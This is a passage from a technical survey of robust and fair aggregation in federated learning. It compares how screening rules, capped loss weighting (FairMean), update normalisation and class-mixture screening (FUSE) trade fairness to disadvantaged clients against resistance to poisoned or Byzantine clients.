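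### Why trimming worked on email and failed on photographs

Zheng and colleagues ran both kinds of screening in their test with two poisoned clients out of ten. Each cell gives average accuracy (%), accuracy variance and worst-client accuracy (%) for the regular clients. The q-FFL column is for comparison.

| Dataset and attack | q-FFL | H-nobs | q-FFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 60.6 / 106.1 / 46.3 | 63.4 / 108.1 / 50.8 | 32.7 / 406.6 / 0.5 |
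| CIFAR-10, pairwise flips | 62.7 / 131.2 / 38.4 | 56.4 / 161.2 / 41.2 | 34.3 / 379.9 / 8.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random flips | 81.7 / 73.7 / 66.0 | 84.2 / 56.8 / 69.6 | 54.2 / 431.6 / 19.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairwise flips | 82.6 / 48.4 / 66.3 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 67.5 | 63.1 / 466.5 / 19.4 |

The trimmed mean did best under label flipping on Spambase, but it does very badly under random flips on CIFAR-10, where the worst regular client gets 0.49% of its test pictures right.

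The most likely explanation is the number of clients that hold each kind of data. If both papers trimmed as many values at each end as there were attackers, both servers kept 60% of the values (12 of 20 on Spambase and 6 of 10 on CIFAR-10). On Spambase, eight nodes hold spam. Even if their values for a parameter all lie at one end, trimming four values from each end still leaves four of them in the average. In the CIFAR-10 split, one or two clients often hold most of a class. Trimming two values from each end can remove the only clients that push the model towards that class, as in the cat example. A client with mostly pictures of that class would then have an accuracy close to zero.

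The models also differ. Logistic regression has one weight per input feature, so a flipped label pushes the weights of typical spam words in the opposite direction from other clients' updates, and trimming can catch that. A convolutional network has several layers of parameters, and trimming each parameter separately can produce a combined update that resembles no client's. Neither paper isolates the effect of trimming parameters separately, and it would not by itself explain why one client is harmed so much more than the others.

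H-nobs did better than expected from the argument against norm screening. It raised the worst client's accuracy in all four attacked settings and the average accuracy in three. The variance improved clearly in only one setting and got worse under both pairwise attacks. These results roughly match the worked example for the case where poisoned clients have large losses and the server discards about the right number of updates.

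Without an attack, H-nobs and the trimmed mean have the same reported results as q-FFL. The server presumably discarded nothing when there were no attackers, so these tests don't show how much harm screening updates as a precaution would do in a network that isn't under attack.

### Whom norm screening rejects

The experiments above measure accuracy, so they show only indirectly which clients the server discarded. In October 2026 Sun and colleagues counted the rejections. Each round had ten honest clients and four Byzantine ones, with $q=1$ and a fairly mild division of the data, and norm screening discarded four updates. The counts cover the first 300 rounds, seven attacks and five random seeds.

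The second column of figures below is an estimate based on the paper's numbers and assumes exactly four rejections in every round. The last column gives the rejection rate under whichever attack was worst for high-loss clients.

| Dataset | Attackers rejected | All honest clients rejected (estimate) | Highest-loss fifth of honest clients rejected | Highest-loss fifth, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
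| CIFAR-10 | 63% | 15% | 35% | 91% |
| MNIST | 61% | 16% | 36% | 92% |
| EMNIST | 66% | 14% | 24% | 70% |
| AG News | 69% | 13% | 22% | 80% |

The clients that fair weighting is meant to help were about twice as likely to be rejected as the average honest client. On each dataset, norm screening also caught no attackers under at least one attack. All four rejections then fell on the ten honest clients. Choosing four of the ten at random would remove 40% of any group of them on average, but the rates in the last column are 70% to 92%.

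Attackers whose updates have normal length can therefore benefit from norm screening. Under sign flipping on CIFAR-10, q-FFL reached 76.5% accuracy without screening and 12.2% with it. Screening also lowered accuracy on the other three datasets, although only two or three of the five screened runs on each dataset reached the end of training. On Spambase, norm screening raised accuracy from 61.1% to 91.0% under an attack of the same name. The results probably differ because of the length of the attackers' vectors, since Zhou and colleagues class their Spambase attack among those with large norms.

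The seven attacks in this audit do not include label flipping. A poisoned client with mostly wrong labels has a large loss and cannot shorten its update while following the protocol, so norm screening might catch it more often than the attacks tested. Sun and colleagues were also comparing norm screening with their own method. Still, the audit is the most direct evidence that screening by length disproportionately removes disadvantaged clients.

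### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

Every rule here except the median requires the server to specify how many updates or values to discard. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when that estimate $\hat f$ differs from the true number of attackers $f$.

If the estimate is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end still includes the third of three huge ones, and that value can move the average any distance. If the estimate is too high, the error stays bounded but grows with the estimate. They measure it by a coefficient $\kappa$, which multiplies the average squared distance between honest updates and their mean. No rule that can withstand $\hat f$ attackers can guarantee a coefficient below

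$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and one combination of rules comes within a constant factor of this limit.

With 20 clients and no attackers, a server set to tolerate two attackers has a coefficient of at least 0.11. This minimum rises to 0.25 if the server is set to tolerate four, and to 0.67 if it is set to tolerate eight. Because the coefficient multiplies the spread of the honest updates, this caution does the most harm in networks with very different clients. Fair weighting usually widens that spread.

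Chen and colleagues conclude that the server should never underestimate the number of attackers and should overestimate it as little as possible. Underestimating matters less under label poisoning with equal weights, because a poisoned client cannot send an arbitrarily long gradient. Overestimating remains just as harmful, because the harm occurs even if nobody attacks. This harm may not show up in average accuracy. When Sun and colleagues configured their own method for more attackers than there were, accuracy held steady while high-loss clients lost influence.

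### Why updates alone cannot identify the attacker

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* argues that the conflict does not come from badly chosen rules. It uses a tiny task in which the model receives two binary inputs and should output 1 if either is 1. Five clients have the example (0, 1) and only the sixth has (1, 0), both with the answer 1.

All six clients were honest, but the server discarded one model per round as a precaution. Both Krum and a trimmed mean repeatedly discarded the sixth client's model. The paper describes its trimmed mean as discarding whole models with the highest and lowest norms, which makes it close to two-sided norm screening. Under both rules, accuracy on the sixth client's data fell from 100% to 50%, while the other five clients stayed at 100%. Fair weighting could not have fixed this, because it cannot increase the influence of an update the server has already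 discarded.

The paper then keeps the same data but changes the task so that the correct answer is the second input. The correct answer for (1, 0) is now 0, so the sixth client's label is wrong and the client is poisoned. All six updates are the same as before. A rule that uses only the updates has to treat this client the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often real networks contain such clients. On the Adult census data, which the experimenters had divided evenly at random, the increases in the accuracy gap between common and uncommon groups were small: Krum widened it by 0.5 points and the trimmed mean widened it by 2.0. The argument also applies only to servers without outside evidence, such as their own correctly labelled examples.

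A server with outside evidence can still reject honest clients if it uses that evidence badly. The same paper tests a defence that measures how each client's model would change fairness and rejects the clients that would reduce it. The defence worked against an attack on CIFAR-10, but on a tiny task it rejected an honest client with rare data, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. It rejected the client because including it made the model less fair in the next round, even though including it was necessary for a fair model in the end.

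### When the plain mean does better

If screening removes the wrong clients, the server may do better without it. Peng and colleagues, whose extended paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, worked out when this is true for label poisoning. They compare two distances. Heterogeneity, $\xi$, is the largest distance between a regular client's gradient and the average of all regular clients' gradients. The disturbance, $A$, is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average.

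The plain mean over all clients is a mixture of the regular and poisoned averages, so if a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, it differs from the regular average by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule differs from the regular average by at most $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule. No rule can have $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of clients are poisoned, because the server cannot identify the regular clients.

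The errors that remain after long training are proportional to $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, with the same constant. Even against the best possible robust rule, the mean has the smaller bound if

$$A<\frac{\xi}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 20% of clients poisoned, this allows the poisoned gradients to be up to 1.67 times as far from the average as the farthest regular gradient. A smaller bound does not always mean a smaller error. But Peng and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any method that treats clients alike, and when $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the mean matches that limit up to a constant factor.

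When clients have similar data, $\xi$ is small and a poisoned gradient is far from the regular ones, so a robust rule can remove it while losing little useful information. When each client has a different class, the regular gradients are far apart, and a gradient computed from wrong labels is no farther from the average than many of them. A robust rule then discards useful regular updates, while the mean keeps every update and the poisoned ones do limited damage.

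The experiments follow this pattern. Ten clients, one of them poisoned, trained single-layer models and small neural networks. For the single-layer model on handwritten digits, the mean was clearly the worst rule when the data were evenly divided. With a moderately uneven division, the best rules were FABA, which repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average, and LFighter, which clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. When each client held data from only one class, the mean was the best rule for both kinds of model, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

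The mean reliably performs best only when the data is divided very unevenly among clients. In a test with small networks on handwritten digits, the mean was best at every strength of attack when the Dirichlet concentration was 0.01, and at all but the strongest when it was 0.03. Zheng and colleagues cite this work as a reason for keeping the mean, but their own splits were more even, with concentrations of 0.5 and 0.1. The trimmed mean collapsed in their tests, which supports their choice, but H-nobs did reasonably well, which makes the case less clear-cut.

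Peng and colleagues give every client the same weight and do not study fairness. Their result requires $A$ to be bounded, but q-FFL puts no limit on the loss weight, so $A$ is no longer bounded. The argument for keeping every client in the average therefore applies to fair training only if something limits the loss weight.

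## Capping the weight a large loss can earn

FairMean, the method of Zheng and colleagues, gives a client more weight as its loss rises, but the weight levels off. The server discards no clients and takes a plain mean of their weighted gradients.

### A weight that levels off

A client with loss $z$ gets the loss weight

$$a(z)=1+k\,\frac{z}{z+s},$$

where $k$ and $s$ are positive settings (the paper writes $\kappa$ and $\tau$). The weight is 1 at a loss of zero, $1+k/2$ at a loss of $s$, and approaches $1+k$ as the loss grows. With $k=s=1$, a loss of 1 earns a weight of 1.5, a loss of 9 earns 1.9, and no loss earns 2.

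This weight is the slope of the transformed loss

$$\phi(z)=z+k\left[z-s\ln\left(1+\frac{z}{s}\right)\right].$$

The curve bends upwards at small losses and then straightens into a line with slope $1+k$, whereas the q-FFL curve keeps getting steeper without limit.

The transformed loss favours equality as well as a low average. Let $F$ be the average loss of the $r$ regular clients. Then

$$\frac1r\sum_i\phi(f_i)=\phi(F)+kD,\qquad D=s\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{F}{s}\right)-\frac1r\sum_i\ln\left(1+\frac{f_i}{s}\right)\right].$$

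The dispersion term $D$ is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero only when all the losses are equal. For the eight regular clients of worked example A, with $k=s=1$, $\phi(F)$ is 0.595 and $D$ is 0.0125. $D$ makes up only about 2% of the objective, so the objective favours equal losses only mildly at these settings.

A round of FairMean works like a round of plain averaging, except that each client multiplies its gradient by $a(z)$ before sending it, where $z$ is the client's loss on its own labels, right or wrong. The server divides the sum of these products by the number of clients, not by the sum of their weights, so the weighting also tends to lengthen the step. In example A, the ten weights add up to 14.0, but the server divides by 10.

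### The cap in the ten-client example

With $k=s=1$, the weights in example A are 1.29 for an ordinary client with a loss of 0.4, 1.55 for the disadvantaged client with a loss of 1.2, and 1.71 for each poisoned client with a loss of 2.4. The last column shows the largest share the two poisoned clients together could reach under each method.

| Method | Seven regular clients | Disadvantaged client | Two poisoned clients | Disadvantaged client, no poisoning | Ceiling for the poisoned pair |
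|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| FairMean, $k=1$, $s=1$ | 64.5% | 11.1% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| FairMean, $k=10$, $s=1$ | 54.5% | 13.0% | 32.5% | 15.7% | 73.3% |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 31.8% | 13.6% | 54.5% | 25% | 100% |

At $k=1$, the poisoned pair gets less than half the share it gets from q-FFL, but the disadvantaged client gains only 1.1 percentage points over plain averaging. At $k=10$, the disadvantaged client gets almost as much as from q-FFL, while the poisoned pair gets 32.5% instead of 54.5%. This is possible because the weight levels off, rising steeply between losses of 0.4 and 1.2 but slowly between 1.2 and 2.4.

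The ceiling follows from the two extreme weights. Suppose a fraction $d$ of clients is poisoned. Their share is largest when their losses are so high that each has a weight of $1+k$, while every regular client has a loss of zero and a weight of 1. The poisoned share is then

$$\frac{d(1+k)}{d(1+k)+(1-d)}=\frac{d(1+k)}{1+dk}.$$

At $d=0.2$ and $k=1$, this is 33.3%. The regular clients are certain to keep more than half of the weight if $k$ is below $(1-2d)/d$. This limit is 3 when 20% of clients are poisoned and 1.33 when 30% are.

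The poisoned pair's share can come close to the ceiling as training progresses. Suppose the model improves until all eight regular clients have a loss of 0.01 and the poisoned pair has 4.6. The pair's share is then 31% at $k=1$ and 68% at $k=10$, compared with 99% under q-FFL at $q=1$. A large $k$ that looks like a good trade-off in example A is therefore much riskier later in training.

The cap limits help for disadvantaged clients in the same way, because the weight depends only on the loss. At $k=1$, one disadvantaged client among ten can get at most 18.2% of the weight, and it gets that much only if every other loss is close to zero.

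In worked example B, where a fifth of clients have flipped all their labels, the model's probability for the true label settles at 0.755 under FairMean with $k=s=1$, compared with 0.80 under plain averaging and 0.64 under q-FFL with $q=1$. If only 1% of clients are poisoned, the probability is 0.98 under FairMean, 0.99 under plain averaging and 0.87 under q-FFL. With FairMean, a single client with flipped labels can no longer pull the probability down to 0.5, but any fair weighting still does some harm in this example.

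The setting $s$ needs to be close to the losses that occur in training. Every weight is near $1+k$ if $s$ is far below them and near 1 if $s$ is far above them, so the shares are almost equal in both cases. Unlike q-FFL's shares, FairMean's therefore depend on the size of the losses and not only on their ratios.

### What the fairness theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues prove that, without poisoning, the model that minimises FairMean's objective, $\phi(F)+kD$, has a dispersion $D$ no larger than that of the model that minimises the average loss. FairMean's model cannot have a lower average loss than the other model, so its $\phi(F)$ is at least as large. But its $\phi(F)+kD$ is no larger, because it minimises that total, so its $D$ must be no larger.

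The theorem compares the best possible models, which training a neural network may not find. It also concerns $D$, computed from training losses, whereas the usual measure of fairness is the variance of test accuracy. Even the variance of the losses could rise. If no loss exceeds $B$, the paper's bounds are

$$\frac{s}{2(B+s)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\le D\le\frac{1}{2s}\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

Together with the theorem, they show only that the variance of the losses is at most $(1+B/s)^2$ times its value under plain averaging. For $s=1$ and $B=1.2$, that factor is 4.84.

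The assumption that no client is poisoned matters most. If some clients are poisoned, the objective the server minimises includes their transformed losses, so making all the losses more equal can mean fitting the wrong labels.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The second theorem allows for poisoning. Let $\Phi$ be the average transformed loss of the regular clients only, which the server would minimise if it knew who they were. With a fraction $d$ of clients poisoned, the direction the server actually uses is

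$$(1-d)\,\nabla\Phi+d\,g_P,$$

where $g_P$ is the average weighted gradient of the poisoned clients. The error is $d(g_P-\nabla\Phi)$.

The theorem needs two bounds. No regular client's gradient is longer than $G$, and no poisoned client's unweighted gradient is further than $A$ from the regular clients' average gradient. For cross-entropy loss, $A$ can be the distance that existed before poisoning plus the $\sqrt2\rho\Gamma$ that relabelling can add. The weighting multiplies distances by at most $1+k$ and can shift each side of the comparison by a further $kG$, so the error is at most

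$$\varepsilon=d\,[(1+k)A+2kG].$$

After $T$ rounds with a sufficiently small step size $\alpha$, the average squared length of $\nabla\Phi$ is at most

$$\frac{2\Phi(w^0)}{\alpha T}+\varepsilon^2.$$

More rounds shrink the fraction but leave $\varepsilon^2$ unchanged. This error floor is proportional to the square of the share of clients that are poisoned, so if $A$ stays the same, halving the number of poisoned clients cuts the floor to a quarter. The floor also grows with $k$. If $A$ and $G$ are equal and a fifth of clients are poisoned, it is $0.04G^2$ at $k=0$ and $0.64G^2$ at $k=1$, sixteen times as high. The two floors belong to different objectives, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that fair weighting improves resistance to poisoning.

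Neither theorem shows that FairMean is fair under attack, because a small gradient means only that training has nearly settled, and the resulting model may still be unfair. The step size must be smaller when $k$ is larger or $s$ is smaller. The analysis assumes that every client takes part in every round with an exact gradient. Zheng and colleagues leave random participation to future work, along with ways to account for genuine differences between clients' data.

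### Measured results

The evidence for fairness under attack is therefore experimental. The table adds FairMean to the ten-client test with two poisoned clients. The last three columns give the best result on each measure among the six rival methods, so these results often come from different methods.

| Dataset and attack | FairMean: average / variance / worst client | Best rival average | Lowest rival variance | Best rival worst client |
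|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 70.2% / 34.5 / 55.9% | 71.5% | 31.8 | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 61.5% / 85.3 / 52.0% | 63.4% | 104.2 | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise flips | 61.4% / 99.3 / 51.0% | 63.1% | 106.3 | 50.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 87.6% / 18.4 / 80.4% | 88.6% | 12.5 | 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random flips | 81.9% / 42.1 / 70.6% | 84.2% | 56.8 | 69.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairwise flips | 82.6% / 32.0 / 71.3% | 84.0% | 48.4 | 67.5% |

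FairMean has the lowest variance and the best worst-client accuracy in all four attacked settings. Its average accuracy is one to two and a half points below the best in each setting. In three of the four settings, its lead on worst-client accuracy is about one point or less, so a different random split could reverse it. The lead in variance is larger, except under pairwise flips on CIFAR-10.

Without an attack, FairMean is not the best method on any measure. On clean Fashion-MNIST, its variance is 18.44, compared with 16.11 for q-FFL and 20.00 for FedAvg. A higher variance than q-FFL's is expected, because the cap limits the extra weight that any client, honest or not, can get for a large loss. On clean CIFAR-10, however, FairMean's variance is lower than q-FFL's, 34.5 against 40.5, so stronger loss weighting did not always produce more uniform accuracy.

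FairMean still beats q-FFL under pairwise flips on Fashion-MNIST when three clients are poisoned instead of two. Its variance is 75.97, compared with 91.99 for q-FFL, and its worst client's accuracy is 60.85%, compared with 56.19%. But the third poisoned client more than doubles FairMean's variance and lowers its worst client's accuracy by over ten points. FairMean's variance is also only 17% lower than q-FFL's, compared with 34% lower when two clients are poisoned.

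In examples A and B, plain averaging resists poisoning best, followed by FairMean and then q-FFL. In the experiments, however, FairMean beat FedAvg on all three measures in every attacked setting, which the simple account of the cap does not explain. One possible reason, suggested earlier for q-FFL, is that loss weighting in an uneven split may also help regular clients whose classes are mostly poisoned. A moderate amount of loss weighting could then work better than either none or a lot.

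The experiments also don't show that the cap itself is responsible. The paper gives no values for $k$, $s$ or $q$, and a very mild q-FFL behaves much like FairMean. In example A, q-FFL with $q=0.16$ gives almost the same shares as FairMean with $k=s=1$. The two methods give clearly different shares only when the losses are far apart. With regular losses of 0.01 and poisoned losses of 4.6, the two poisoned clients together get about 40% of the weight under this q-FFL and 31% under FairMean. A fair comparison would tune $q$ as carefully as $k$ and $s$, and use larger networks.

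### Who applies the cap

In FairMean, each client caps its own weight and sends the server only the product of that weight and its gradient. A poisoned client follows the protocol, so its weight stays below $1+k$, but a Byzantine client can ignore the formula and send a vector a thousand times as long, which the server would average like any other.

The server could calculate the weights if clients sent their losses and gradients separately. A client that lied about its loss would then gain at most a factor of $1+k$. It could still send an arbitrarily long gradient, so the server would also have to limit the length of the update to protect against Byzantine clients.

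### Giving every update the same length

*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) limits the weight a large loss can earn by scaling every client's update to length 1 before the server computes the shortest weighted average of the updates. Multiplying a loss by a constant greater than 1 lengthens its gradient, but the scaling removes the extra length.

They tested the multiplication attack on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client, averaging over five runs. The attack affected every method that did not normalise updates, q-FFL most of all. FedMGDA+ did slightly better with the attack than without it. They also tried normalising the updates in q-FFL, but training became very unstable at large values of $q$.

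FairMean's cap limits a client's weight but not the length of its gradient. When the model gives true labels a probability of 0.99 in a two-class task, the output error is about 100 times as large on a wrong label as on a correct one. With $k=s=1$, a poisoned client's weighted gradient can therefore be nearly 180 times as long as a regular client's, even though its weight is only 1.8 times as large. Normalisation removes this difference by scaling both to length 1.

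Normalisation still leaves the poisoned gradient pointing in the wrong direction. It also works against fairness, because it gives a well-served client's tiny gradient the same length as a disadvantaged client's large one. *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024) also averages normalised gradients, to resist Byzantine clients with less computation than other robust rules.

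FedMGDA+ also limits how far each client's share of the weight can move, keeping it within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, usually $1/n$ for $n$ clients. With ten clients and $\epsilon=0.1$, no client can have more than 20% of the weight. At $\epsilon=0$ the shares are fixed, as in ordinary averaging, and at $\epsilon=1$ they are unrestricted. When clients had different kinds of data, some intermediate values of $\epsilon$ gave higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10 than FedAvg did.

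*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) shows why each client's weight needs a limit. Suppose one client sends the gradient $g$ and an attacker sends $-g$. The shortest weighted average of the clients' gradients puts half the weight on each of these two, which gives zero, and training stops. With a cap of 20% per client, the opposing pair can have at most 40% of the weight, so the other clients get at least 60%.

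A test of this cap on CIFAR-10 used ten clients and an attacker that sent a noisy, reversed copy of one client's gradient. Under attack, capping the shares gave much higher accuracy for the individual clients than the uncapped method. Without an attack, accuracy was about the same. However, the capped direction may no longer lower every client's loss, and the conflicts get worse as the cap gets tighter. The test did not involve wrong labels, although the gradients of mislabelled examples can also point almost opposite to those of correct ones.

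### Shortening suspicious updates instead of discarding them

Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FairRFL*, study clients that want the shared model to suit their own data. Such a selfish client has correct labels but exaggerates its update to pull the average towards its own model. Discarding the update would lose useful data, so the server tries to undo the exaggeration:

1. It computes the length of every update and takes the median length.
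2. It flags updates that exceed the median by more than 2.5 times a robust estimate of the spread, based on the median distance from the median.
3. It mixes each flagged update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates until the result has the median length.
4. It averages the corrected updates with the rest.

In the paper's small example, five updates have lengths of 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.02. The median is 1.1 and the threshold is 1.75, so the server flags only the last update, which comes from the selfish client. That client's honest update would have been (0.40, 0.90), and the corrected update is (0.52, 0.96).

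This penalizes disadvantaged clients less than norm screening does, but it can still cancel their extra weight. In example A under q-FFL, with gradients of equal length before weighting, the disadvantaged client's update is three times as long as an ordinary one. If the ordinary updates have nearly the same length, the server flags the longer update and shortens it to the median length. The client then has ordinary influence rather than none. The same happens to the two poisoned clients. The corrected update is also shifted towards the coordinate-wise median, which can point the wrong way when clients hold different classes.

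FairRFL combines this correction with a version of q-FFL in which each client has its own exponent. In the pseudocode, client $i$'s exponent is $q$ times the median loss divided by the client's own loss, so it falls as the loss rises. With $q=1$ and unchanged losses, the disadvantaged client in example A gets a 17% share and the poisoned pair gets 37%, both better than under ordinary q-FFL. The paper's prose suggests the inverse ratio, which would give the poisoned pair 99%, so anyone using the method should check which version the code contains.

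Augello and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients, each holding only two classes, on CIFAR-10 and on sensor recordings of human activity. Selfish clients made up to 30% of the network and strongly exaggerated their updates. With no defence, accuracy fell as low as 18.9%. At the chosen threshold, the server flagged every selfish client and some honest ones. Adding ordinary q-FFL to the correction sometimes made accuracy less uniform than the correction alone, raising the standard deviation by up to 13%. The version with individual exponents made accuracy more uniform. The selfish clients had correct labels and oversized updates, so the results do not show how the method handles clients that compute honest gradients from wrong labels.

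### Treating examples and groups differently

All the methods above give each client a single weight. If only some of a client's labels are wrong, a limit on individual examples can be more precise. Li, Beirami and colleagues extend TERM to two levels for data with both noisy labels and rare classes. With clients as the groups, the method first combines the losses $\ell_{ij}$ of client $i$'s $m_i$ examples using a negative tilt $u$:

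$$R_i=\frac1u\ln\left(\frac1{m_i}\sum_j e^{u\ell_{ij}}\right).$$

It then combines the values $R_i$ across clients using a positive tilt $t$, so clients with a large $R_i$ gain influence in the network. Examples with unusually large losses still lose influence within their client.

This can separate two clients that have the same average loss. Suppose 60% of a poisoned client's labels are correct, each with a loss of 0.4, and 40% are wrong, each with a loss of 2.4. Its average loss is 1.2, the same as that of a disadvantaged client whose examples all have a loss of 1.2. With $u=-2$, the poisoned client's $R_i$ falls to 0.65, and the wrong labels get 1.2% of the weight within the client instead of 40%. The disadvantaged client's $R_i$ stays at 1.2, so a positive $t$ gives it more weight than the poisoned one.

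The method fails in two similar cases. If all of a client's labels are wrong and each example has a loss of 2.4, its $R_i$ is also 2.4, and the positive tilt gives the client more weight. If a disadvantaged client has 60% easy examples and 40% rare ones with a loss of 2.4, the negative tilt suppresses the rare examples just as it would suppress wrong labels.

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Level Compositional Optimization* (2022) applies two-level tilting to four small datasets, with nearly 30% of the labels reshuffled and one rare example for every 20 common ones. Its new training algorithm, SMVR, achieved the highest accuracy overall and on the rare class. The test grouped examples by class rather than by client, and it was meant to evaluate the algorithm. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) analyzes theoretically how noise and outliers affect the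 tilted loss, including for losses with no upper limit.

A blunter approach is to drop the examples with the largest losses and then optimise for the highest-loss part of what remains. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) propose this in *DORO* for ordinary training on pooled data. They start from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which in one common form minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. This protects minorities without needing to know who belongs to them, but those examples also tend to include the mislabelled ones.

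They demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, DRO was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training. After they removed 1,000 examples with large losses, DRO became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which hardly affected ordinary training but made DRO unstable again and much less accurate.

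For each batch of $n$ examples, DORO works as follows:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the fraction $\epsilon$ with the largest losses.
3. Apply DRO to the rest and update the model.

The tests measured accuracy across demographic groups and other subpopulations rather than clients. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, accuracy on the worst-served group was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with the form of DRO described above and 72.2% with DORO. On a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. Zhai and colleagues say that DORO consistently improves on DRO in both average and worst-group accuracy. With a second form of DRO, however, switching to DORO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from 67.8% to 68.3%, a gain well within the margin of error. They also used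 group labels in the validation data to choose the final models, and a user may not have those labels.

Choosing the fraction $\epsilon$ presents the same difficulty as choosing the number of updates to screen. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO dropped 0.5% of the examples, and it fell when DORO dropped too many. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so dropping 1% could in principle remove every example of the group that most needs help.

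Zhai and colleagues prove that minimising DORO's objective gives a model whose worst-case loss on clean data is close to the best possible, if $\epsilon$ is at least the true fraction of outliers and the losses are not too widely spread. The guarantee does not cover the training procedure. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data. The filter also depends on the current model, so once a network has memorised a wrong label, the loss on that example is small and DORO keeps it.

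## Telling a disadvantaged client from a poisoned one

Capping the weights limits the harm a poisoned client can do, but it does not show which client is poisoned. The clients' losses and updates do not always contain enough information to tell.

Suppose phones jointly train a model to name the food in photographs. Most of the owners are American and label strips of fried potato "fries". One owner is a Londoner, who correctly labels them "chips". Another is an American whose labels an attacker has changed from "fries" to "chips". If the two phones hold the same photographs, their datasets are identical, although one client is disadvantaged and the other is poisoned.

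Both clients compute the same loss and gradient in every round, so any rule that uses only losses and updates must treat them alike. The best weight for such a client depends on how common disadvantaged and poisoned clients are, which the server cannot learn from training.

Most disadvantaged clients are easier to tell from poisoned ones than the Londoner is. The client with the rare breed of dog, for example, labels its pictures as anyone else would. To help tell the two kinds of client apart, the server can hold some examples whose labels it trusts, or make an assumption about how regular clients differ from one another. But trusted pictures of common breeds don't show whether "dog" is the right label for a rare one, and a false assumption makes the server reject honest clients.

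### Fair updates as mixtures of classes

FUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that regular clients differ only in their proportions of each class. One client may have more cats than another, but the cats and their labels come from the same distribution on every client. This assumption excludes the Londoner's phone, where "chips" means something different.

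Let $p_{ic}$ be the fraction of client $i$'s examples that belong to class $c$. Let $\ell_c$ be the current model's average loss on that class and $g_c$ the average update the class would produce, which Sun and colleagues call its direction. Apart from sampling error, a regular client's loss and unweighted update are then

$$F_i=\sum_c p_{ic}\,\ell_c,\qquad \Delta_i=\sum_c p_{ic}\,g_c.$$

Under q-FFL the client sends

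$$u_i=F_i^{\,q}\Delta_i=\sum_c a_{ic}\,g_c,\qquad a_{ic}=F_i^{\,q}\,p_{ic}.$$

The coefficients $a_{ic}$ are never negative, and they add up to $F_i^{\,q}$ because the proportions add up to 1. Fair weighting therefore changes their total, called the mass, but not their proportions. The possible regular updates lie in a cone, the set of all non-negative mixtures of the class directions.

For example, suppose the model's loss is 0.4 on cats, 0.4 on dogs and 2.0 on frogs. A client with half cats and half dogs has a loss of 0.4, and at $q=1$ its coefficients for cats, dogs and frogs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. A client with half cats and half frogs has a loss of 1.2 and coefficients of 0.6, 0 and 0.6. If the server can recover these coefficients from the second client's update, it can infer without seeing any of the client's examples that the client has many frogs and a loss of 1.2.

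### How FUSE screens an update

The server needs a small set of correctly labelled examples, 20 per class in the experiments. That means 200 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 80 news articles for AG News, which has four topics. Each round has five steps:

1. The server runs the current model on the trusted examples of each class to estimate the loss $\ell_c$ and the direction $g_c$.
2. For each client's update, it finds the non-negative coefficients whose mixture comes closest to the update. This is a non-negative least-squares fit.
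3. It adds up each client's coefficients to get the mass. It discards updates whose mass is more than 2.5 times the median, up to the number of attackers $f$ it has been told to expect.
4. It computes each remaining update's residual, the fraction of its squared length that the best mixture fails to reproduce. It uses the rest of its $f$ rejections on the updates with the largest residuals.
5. It adds up the surviving updates and divides by the sum of their estimated loss weights, as described earlier, to keep the step from growing too long.

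The last step uses losses estimated from the same fit. Clients never report a loss, so they cannot lie about it directly. Dividing a client's coefficients by their total gives its estimated class proportions, and averaging the trusted class losses with those proportions as weights gives its estimated loss. In the example, coefficients of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 become proportions of one half, zero and one half, and the estimated loss is 1.2.

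The two tests detect different attacks. If an attacker copies an honest update and multiplies it by five, the result stays inside the cone, but its mass is five times too large. A vector of ordinary length in an unnatural direction can pass the mass test, but no mixture of classes fits it well.

The estimates were fairly good on MNIST, where the correlation between a client's mass and its true loss weight was 0.94 and the average error in the estimated loss was 0.05. The fit is worse when it uses all of a large network's parameters. At a checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the best mixture typically left 82% of the squared length of an honest update unexplained across the whole network, but only 8% in the last layer. On the three image datasets, FUSE therefore tests only the last layer, although it still averages complete updates.

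### A disadvantaged client can fail the mass test

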